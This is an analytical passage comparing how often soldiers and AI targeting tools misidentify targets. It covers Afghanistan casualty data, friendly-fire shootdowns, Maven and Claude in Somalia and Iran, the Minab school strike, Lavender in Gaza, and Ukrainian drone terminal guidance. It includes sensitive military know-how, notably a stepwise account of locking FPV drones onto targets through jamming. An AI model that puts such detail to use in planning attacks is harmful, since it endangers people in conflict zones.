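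Recent wars have produced one possible repeat, the crash of a Ukrainian F-16 during a Russian missile and drone attack in August 2024, which killed its pilot, Oleksii Mes. A Wall Street Journal column, summarised by Oliynyk (2025) in *WSJ*, blamed a Patriot battery. According to the column's sources, Link 16, a data link that can help crews recognise friendly aircraft, was disabled on the Patriots that Ukraine received. Ukraine hasn't confirmed this account, and soon after the crash two senior American officials called friendly fire from a Patriot unlikely, according to The Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire* (2024). If the column is right, the Patriot crew lacked the same kind of shared information as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

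## How often people misidentify targets

The Patriot crews of 2003 acted on a machine's mistakes, but people also misidentify targets on their own. How often they do matters because a machine that makes many errors could still be better than soldiers who make more. Trabucco and Heller, who think machines may eventually outperform soldiers, write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghanistan war.

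### Where "nearly half" comes from

They cite CNA (2018), a paper by the analyst Larry Lewis for a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Lewis claims more narrowly that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused. Most of the rest were collateral damage, meaning harm to people near a correct target.

Insurgents caused most of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. *Recounting the Dead*, an article in the journal Armed Forces & Society, puts their share at over 80%. American and NATO forces caused 39% of civilian deaths in 2008 and 9% in 2012, according to UN figures in USIP's *Afghanistan's Lesson*. If half of those deaths resulted from misidentified targets, these forces' mistakes accounted for roughly 20% of all civilian deaths in 2008 and under 5% in 2012.

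The figure probably doesn't describe the whole war either. Lewis gives no years, counts or footnote for it. In an earlier paper, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), he called misidentification the "primary cause" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and cited a study he had worked on with Sarah Sewall of Harvard. That study, Sewall and Lewis (2010), covers civilians the American-led coalition killed or wounded, mainly in 2009 and the first half of 2010. Lewis also writes that reliable numbers only became available in 2009, the eighth year of the war. He worked on further studies until 2012, so the 2018 figure may include some later data.

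Air strikes were the largest cause of the casualties until 2009. In the first half of 2010 the largest cause was "escalation of force", in which soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy fire at somebody who seems to threaten them. A soldier who shoots a driver for failing to stop may have seen the car and driver clearly and misjudged only what the driver meant to do.

"About half" is also a share of the harm, not an error rate. In the formula for campaign harm, misidentification causes half the harm when

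p × w = (1 − p) × c

In the invented example used earlier, an attack on the wrong target harms three civilians and a correct one harms 0.2. Wrong-target attacks then cause half of the civilian harm if they make up 6.25% of all attacks. If correct attacks harm only 0.02 civilians each, wrong-target attacks cause half of the harm at about 0.7%. The same share of harm is therefore consistent with an army picking the wrong target once in 16 attacks or once in 150.

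### Mistakes on the ground

Trabucco and Heller illustrate the tasks that the law requires with an example of village women carrying sickles, which comes from a real attack. In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for the past week, and had previously attacked them from a position near the ridge. The soldiers saw no headscarves, so they thought the people were men, and one person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The soldiers' commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four, all aged 6 to 17. The girls had been cutting grass for their animals and were using their headscarves to carry it.

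In another of CNA's cases, from February 2010, American snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. The Afghan police beside them then recognised him as a local farmer.

Later that month, a drone crew watched two vehicles, and later a third, for about three and a half hours in Uruzgan province. A Special Forces team nearby expected an attack. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up 12 kilometres from the team. Analysts watching the same video elsewhere reported seeing children, but they could reach the team only through the drone crew, and the team never learned of the report. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running away in the bright clothes that Afghan women wear. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic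 issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis describes what seems to be the same strike. He says the troops knew that enemy fighters were in a certain direction, looked that way with the drone, and settled on the nearest thing they found.

Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. Fratricide accounted for 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, and for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed, according to research that Trabucco and Heller cite. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties. These shares are high partly because the Iraqi army inflicted so few losses. They also depend heavily on single events. At Nasiriyah in 2003, a Marine company called for air support without knowing that another company had crossed a bridge ahead of it. The aircraft attacked the company ahead at least eight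 times and killed at least ten Marines, which would be more than half of the 19.

### Aircraft shot down by mistake

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

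Kahn and colleagues count this as rejecting a correct identification, but somebody still had to infer from the recorded height, speed and code that the aircraft was an airliner. Bode and Watts treat this case and the shootdowns of two other airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020, as failures in how people and machines worked together.

Aegis was also in use on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jet for one of the missiles. Both aviators ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship also fired at a second F/A-18, whose crew was ready to eject when the missile passed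 one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) summarizes the findings of the Navy's investigation as "a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment". The Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the voyage, and the people on duty that night didn't know it wasn't working. The Link 16 data link had dropped out several times. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

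The ship was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's mission. The Navy's summary, quoted by Seawaves, lists the lack of joint training first. During the attack, the crew ignored or didn't hear calls for a ceasefire.

Investigators still blamed the captain, judging his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy later found that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected its other ships too. It has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown.

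Far less is public about the three American F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missiles fired from the ground or from aircraft. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). All six crew members survived.

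A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the usual procedure is to send an IFF query and, if there is no friendly reply, to go and look. He found the incident "perplexing" because allied pilots train to follow procedures that should prevent such mistakes, and he said an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. A day earlier an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, which gave the Kuwaitis reason to be nervous but doesn't establish why anyone fired.

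The latest case is an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that the pilot, who survived, ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Until the investigation ends, nobody can use this case as evidence about human eyesight, faulty IFF or software.

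### A Ranger who still wants a person to decide

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes misidentifying a target while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. They were twenty hours into a firefight, and intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

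Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine decide in close combat on the ground, because such combat requires judgement and AI only compares what it senses with patterns it has learned. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from behaviour, context and social cues. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

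His own story does not clearly support this. He was an experienced leader with elite soldiers, and his judgement failed. A machine given the same reports would probably have fired too, because the reports all agreed. He lacked a source of information that could have contradicted the others, and better software might provide one, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

His argument is stronger for the child by the road, where the difficulty is judging intent. But soldiers misjudge it too. Lewis recalls an observer at UN talks in 2017 worrying that an autonomous weapon couldn't tell when an apparent fighter was mentally ill. He writes that American soldiers in Afghanistan several times killed people who seemed to pose a threat, and only later discovered that they were mentally ill or impaired.

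### Which mistakes better machine perception could remove

People misidentify targets mainly because they can't see clearly, expect the wrong thing, lack information, or don't share what they know. Most cases involve more than one of these causes. The right-hand column below is an estimate, since nobody can rerun the events.

| Case | Main causes | Would better machine perception have helped? |
|---|---|---|
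| Girls cutting grass, 2011 | Poor perception, wrong expectations | Probably |
| Farmer in the ditch, 2010 | Poor perception, poor coordination | Probably, if the object was in clear view |
| Vehicles in Uruzgan, 2010 | Wrong expectations, poor coordination | Little, since analysts had already seen children |
| Marines at Nasiriyah, 2003 | Missing information, poor coordination | Perhaps, by recognising Marine vehicles |
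| Ramos's platoon, 2009 | Missing information, perhaps poor perception | Perhaps |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Wrong expectations, poor coordination | Little, since the radar data were correct |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Missing information, poor coordination | Perhaps, by telling a jet from a missile |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

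Machines can help most with errors caused by poor perception. Trabucco and Heller list many things that make soldiers see badly, including heat, noise, lack of sleep, stress and having to do two tasks at once. They also cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns. None of these affects software, and a good detector with a good camera might well have distinguished a sickle from a rifle. A soldier with a better telescope might have done so too, and Lewis recommended long-range optics for this purpose in 2013.

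Wrong expectations are harder to remove. In combat, people are more likely to mistake an unknown vehicle for an enemy one because they expect to meet the enemy. In 1988, Aegis gave its crew correct data, but it made no difference because the crew were afraid and had already made up their minds. More accurate data would not have helped unless the system had also clearly warned them that the data contradicted their belief, or had been able to block the launch. Letting the machine make the whole decision would remove the effect of the crew's expectations, but also their chance to catch its errors.

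Recognition software can sometimes make up for missing information. The pilots at Nasiriyah had been told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge, and they described their targets as pickup trucks. Software that recognised the vehicles could have shown that both beliefs were wrong. But sometimes nothing in the image would reveal the error. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, discusses the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, so a more accurate weapon would still have hit the embassy.

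Coordination depends mostly on organisation. Analysts had already spotted the children in Uruzgan, as a detector could have, but their report went no further than the drone crew. A better detector would not have made the Gettysburg's crew hear the calls to cease fire either.

Besides seeing better, a machine might misidentify fewer people because it can risk waiting before it fires, as Arkin argues. Lewis writes that misidentification often happens when troops fire in self-defence at people who seem hostile, so Arkin's argument applies to many of these cases, including the observation post in Kunar. But troops with a remotely controlled camera or gun could also wait, without letting software choose the target. Distance isn't enough by itself, though. The drone crew over Uruzgan was safe, but it was trying to protect people in danger.

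People can also improve. From 2009, the coalition in Afghanistan told its forces to consider alternatives to firing, trained them better, and had them study normal life in an area before an operation. It caused fewer civilian casualties over time, and CNA reports no apparent harm to the missions or to friendly troops. The fall in the coalition's share of civilian deaths, from 39% to 9%, may also reflect more killing by insurgents. Still, comparisons between future machines and soldiers should use soldiers with this training rather than those of 2008.

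### Why nobody can state a fair error rate

An error rate needs a count of mistakes and a count of the occasions on which people could have made one. Both are poor.

Armies fail to notice many of their own mistakes. Before 2009 there was no reliable count of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The small office that then tracked them depended on what units reported and had too few staff to check it. According to Sewall and Lewis, the coalition's commander was still asking in February 2010 whether incidents were linked to particular units, and getting no answer. After an air strike with no troops nearby, it can be hard to establish whether any civilians died.

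Counts of misidentification also depend on how incidents are classified and named. *Mistakes in War* (2024) separates target misidentification from failing to notice civilians near a target and from civilians entering the area after the weapon's release. If a crew bombs a house without seeing the family inside, an investigator could reasonably choose either of the first two labels, and the choice would change the "about half" figure. On 6 December 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the official term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). Read literally, the new term could also cover an attack on civilians, which would make it harder to compare counts from before and after the change.

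Correct decisions not to fire are even harder to count. Sewall and Lewis heard of several cases in which soldiers took risks to avoid harming civilians, but only by talking to troops. Official reporting requirements commonly covered only bad news, and many commanders said they didn't reward such restraint because they expected it. Sewall and Lewis concluded that it was difficult to compare the number of harmful incidents with the number soldiers had avoided.

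Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers watch 1,000 harmless people who look suspicious and shoot 10 of them, along with 40 real fighters. Of the people they shot, 20% were harmless, but they shot only 1% of the harmless people they watched. Researchers who have no record of the other 990 can calculate the 20% but not the 1%. Tests of recognition software often report a figure like the 1%, the share of harmless objects that the software mistakes for targets. Comparing the soldiers' 20% with a machine's 1% would make the machine look twenty times better, even though both wrongly targeted the same share of the harmless cases they saw.

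Lewis proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people in actual use. The comparison would be fair only if the weapons had similar missions, since an autonomous weapon that hunts submarines will misidentify fewer civilians than a patrol in a village, however good the patrol is. Armies could start by recording a sample of the occasions when soldiers held fire and running recognition software on the same video.

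## Civilian deaths where AI helped select targets

Software has helped choose targets in several wars, and in a few of them outsiders have tried to count the civilians who died. The software used in Somalia, Syria, Gaza and Iran was decision support, and people approved the strikes. These cases are therefore evidence about what machine perception adds, how fast armies attack and how many targets they hit, but only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because in each case a person could have refused. The rules states are discussing in Geneva would probably not cover these systems. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) explains that the UN definition requires a single system to both select and strike the target.

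The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. As Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a commander can click on a target on the screen and get suggestions for which unit should attack it, with which weapons and from which direction. In late 2024 Anthropic's Claude became part of the system. Users could then ask for a ranked list of targets, such as radar stations in order of importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

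### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed American special forces, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which takes the date from Katrina Manson's book. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) uses the group's records to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

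| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths came from more strikes, and 19 from more deaths per strike. The second figure is uncertain because the counts are small. Chance alone could easily produce the difference between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31).

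The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, while the American military admits to five. The Airwars range counts only incidents that American forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. Shabibi's study counts 104 deaths across its two periods, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign, so it seems to include weaker reports as well.

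A bigger problem is that the American rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes would probably have led to more strikes, and more deaths per strike, even without AI.

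The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period combines about 15 months of strict rules with nine months of loose ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the software. Comparing only the nine months of loose rules before Maven with the months after it would be fairer, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

In later years, the number of American strikes in Somalia has followed the president and the rules on strikes much more closely than the development of Maven. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 strikes during President Biden's term and at least 207 in the first year and a half of Trump's second. Trump loosened the rules in both his terms, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 111 Airstrikes in Somalia*. The Pentagon kept developing Maven throughout,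 so if the software had been the main cause, strikes shouldn't have fallen so far under Biden.

Maven may still have made the looser rules easier to use. A commander who is free to strike more often needs more targets, and finding them was one of Maven's purposes. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, so some of the later strikes probably did not use it.

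Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they provide almost as little evidence that Maven increased harm.

Better recognition would probably have changed few of these outcomes. The hard questions in Somalia were often whether a man belonged to the insurgent group al-Shabaab, which drone video seldom settles, and how sure an officer had to be before killing him. The government had just lowered the level of certainty it required.

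### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who again draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

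Shabibi identifies the vehicle as one that three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Helicopters fired on it and killed two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm. The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so it hasn't accepted that the men were civilians. The evidence linking them to Maven's detection comes from journalists.

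If that account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a more accurate detector would have found it too. A less accurate one might have missed it, in which case the three men would probably have survived.

Maven detected the vehicle but didn't show who was in it, which the commander needed to know to make a good decision. With soldiers on the ground 300 metres away, an unexpected vehicle may have looked like enemy reinforcements. If the vehicle had been carrying fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives. But finding more objects also gives a commander more decisions to make.

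### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed much of the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Parents were arriving to take their children home because the bombing had begun. Investigators think a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

The building had once been part of a navy base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016. The school also had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But records from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled it a military target.

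An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its database entry.

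The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence. CNN's sources said senior officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, then used the old data to produce the strike's coordinates.

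Few people were left whose job was to catch such a mistake. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a post in a partisan newsletter. The Pentagon had cut about 90% of its staff for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

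American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had more time than that to review each target, because the two countries had spent thousands of hours preparing their lists. But they also added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before the strikes. People who know the vetting process told the Washington Post that the older targets may not have been vetted again (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

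Estimates of the death toll vary by source:

- Iranian officials gave a figure of at least 175 in March. Iranian state media later reported 168 children and 14 adults, which makes 182.
- NPR reported at least 165 civilians, in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).
- Bloomberg's figure is more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A letter to the Pentagon from the US senator Tim Kaine (2026) also refers to more than 150 civilians.
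- The Los Angeles Times estimated that 120 children died, and the Associated Press put the number at over 100, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has been slow to publish anything. Within a week, its first assessments indicated that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command then led an inquiry and submitted its findings in April. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the deeper intelligence review that almost always follows a strike of this importance. One official told him that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

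Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Most public information about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whose agencies may share the blame.

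### What AI did at Minab

The Pentagon acknowledges using AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools were helping his forces sift through data in seconds. People familiar with the system told the Washington Post that Maven had suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference matters less if officers examined each suggestion carefully than if they mostly accepted them.

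No public evidence shows that either program put the school on the list. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that one did, because the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and the site was probably on a list already. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

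In March, officials told The New York Times that people were to blame for the error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives the same explanation. But six months later, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found overreliance on AI to be one of several contributing causes. Staff had used Maven to build and vet lists in minutes that used to take hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than Bloomberg's report.

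The two accounts are compatible. People had labeled the site a naval base long before the strike, so Maven almost certainly didn't misidentify the playground from an image. Its recognition models have done poorly in tests, but that doesn't explain the strike. More plausibly, the software made the old label look current by attaching coordinates and a rank to it, and staff relied on the software for a check it wasn't performing. That would be automation bias, although nobody has published interviews with the staff that would confirm it.

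Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. The change suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the software caused the accident.

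CSIS reports that the AI system Maven allowed American forces to strike ten times as many targets in a day as before. If so, it probably also cut the time that people could spend on each one. Commanders could have used the same speed to check a shorter list more thoroughly, but they chose to strike more targets.

Better image recognition could have prevented this strike, but only if somebody had run it on recent images and acted on the result. According to Semafor, software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but reviewers normally request this only after noticing something odd. It is unclear whether anybody did so here. The analyst had recognised the changes in 2019 without better software, but the correction never reached the target list. A missile that could recognise a school and abort its attack might also have saved the children, if its users had allowed it to abort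 attacks on targets they had approved.

The legal duty to take all feasible precautions doesn't depend on who or what made the mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States broke this duty even if nobody meant to hit a school. The warnings in the targeting platform strengthen that argument, because heeding them would have taken some time and, at worst, removed some targets from the first day's list.

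### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used AI to suggest targets on an even larger scale. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

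Most of the public information about Lavender comes from an article that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had direct experience with such systems. By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It looked for features that known militants shared, such as changing phones often or belonging to a particular messaging group. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

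About two weeks into the war, officers checked by hand a sample of several hundred of the 37,000 people Lavender had flagged, and found that it was right in about 90% of cases. The army then approved its general use. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them would have had little or no connection to a militant group. Some of the people Lavender misidentified had the same name as a fighter, or had a phone that once belonged to one.

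The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civil servant or a fighter's cousin. They also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and more than 100 for a senior commander. The army often bombed junior men at home at night with unguided bombs, because it didn't want to waste expensive ones on them.

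The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is just a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that commanders assess proportionality before each strike. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

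These accounts conflict less than they seem. A database can produce a ranked list, and an army can require independent checks that tired officers rush through in practice. The dispute is mainly about how people used the list, and outsiders can't settle it without the strike records. In December 2024, The New York Times supported part of the officers' story, reporting that an order at the start of the war let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had obeyed the law.

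Better recognition could have reduced the 10% error rate, but it wouldn't have prevented most of the harm the officers described. In an invented example, ten strikes on homes each kill five bystanders, and one of the ten targets isn't a militant. The strikes kill 51 civilians, including the misidentified target. Perfect recognition would prevent the mistaken strike and save six of them. The other 45 would still die beside correctly identified targets. In the harm formula, these deaths are part of c, the incidental harm of a correct strike.

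Accuracy also depends on who counts as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said the data used to train Lavender included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A more capable program trained on the same data would have applied that definition of a militant more consistently.

### The militaries' case for these tools

Armed forces and their suppliers argue that AI targeting protects civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Cooper says that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Israel has said that the Gospel lets it hit Hamas hard while doing little harm to people who aren't involved.

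None of these statements includes a count of civilians spared or a comparison of similar strikes with and without the software. Official casualty counts are also a poor basis for such a comparison. In Somalia, the American military has confirmed five civilian deaths, while Airwars finds at least 91, a gap large enough that it could hide an improvement.

The strongest argument on the militaries' side is that the tools could catch errors in target lists. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically check each target against public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder. Such a check would very likely have flagged the school at Minab, which had been visible in commercial satellite images for years. Software could also recheck thousands of old entries that analysts never have time to revisit. Jack Shanahan, the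 retired general who led Project Maven in its first years, said he could barely find people for targeting jobs even in 2017.

An army could test this by recording how many targets the software removed from its lists and how many of those were schools, clinics or homes. It would also have to record what commanders did with the warnings, since the commanders who approved the Minab strike had reportedly ignored warnings they already had.

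## Drones that complete attacks on their own

Maven and Lavender helped people find targets but didn't steer any weapons. Much of the AI on drones in Ukraine flies the drone into a target that a person has picked. Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small craft that a pilot flies using live video from an on-board camera.

### From lock to impact

Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025. An attack with VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, goes roughly like this:

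1. The pilot enters a PIN code and flies towards the target area, watching live video with an enlarged inset.
2. If jamming weakens the signal on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone.
3. The pilot finds a target and locks on to it.
4. The software takes over and steers for the selected point. While the radio link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the aim, for example towards thinner armour.
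5. If the link fails, the drone flies on and hits the target without the pilot.

A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, such as a truck. One algorithm tracks the truck from frame to frame, a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline, and another algorithm flies the drone.

Terminal guidance helps because Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot without guidance loses control just before impact. The video can also arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit by hand. According to CSIS, drones now lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, and from up to two kilometres in good conditions. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*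 describes a video feed, intercepted by the Russians, in which a drone stays locked on and continues after losing its signal.

Whether anyone can call off the attack depends on where the jamming starts. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. If jamming starts 300 metres from the target, the pilot can intervene for the first 25 seconds but not for the last 11. If jamming covers the whole approach, the pilot cannot intervene after locking on.

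### Weapons that choose for themselves

Terminal guidance follows whatever the pilot marked, but other weapons search an area and select a target on their own. The oldest common kind is the radar-seeking loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990. It dives on any radar whose signal matches one in its memory. Few civilian objects emit such signals, so the weapon is unlikely to target a bus by mistake, but it can't detect whether the radar is next to a hospital.

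The most famous case is much less clear. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya described attacks in 2020 on retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find". It didn't say that a Kargu-2 had selected its own target in any particular attack or had killed anybody, though many news stories then reported that a machine had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer said that an operator has to order each strike. A drone without a data link may only be finishing an attack on a target that somebody marked.

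The evidence from Ukraine is better. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly selected targets without asking an operator to authorise the strike. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) puts their use at 30 to 50 a day, in test configurations.

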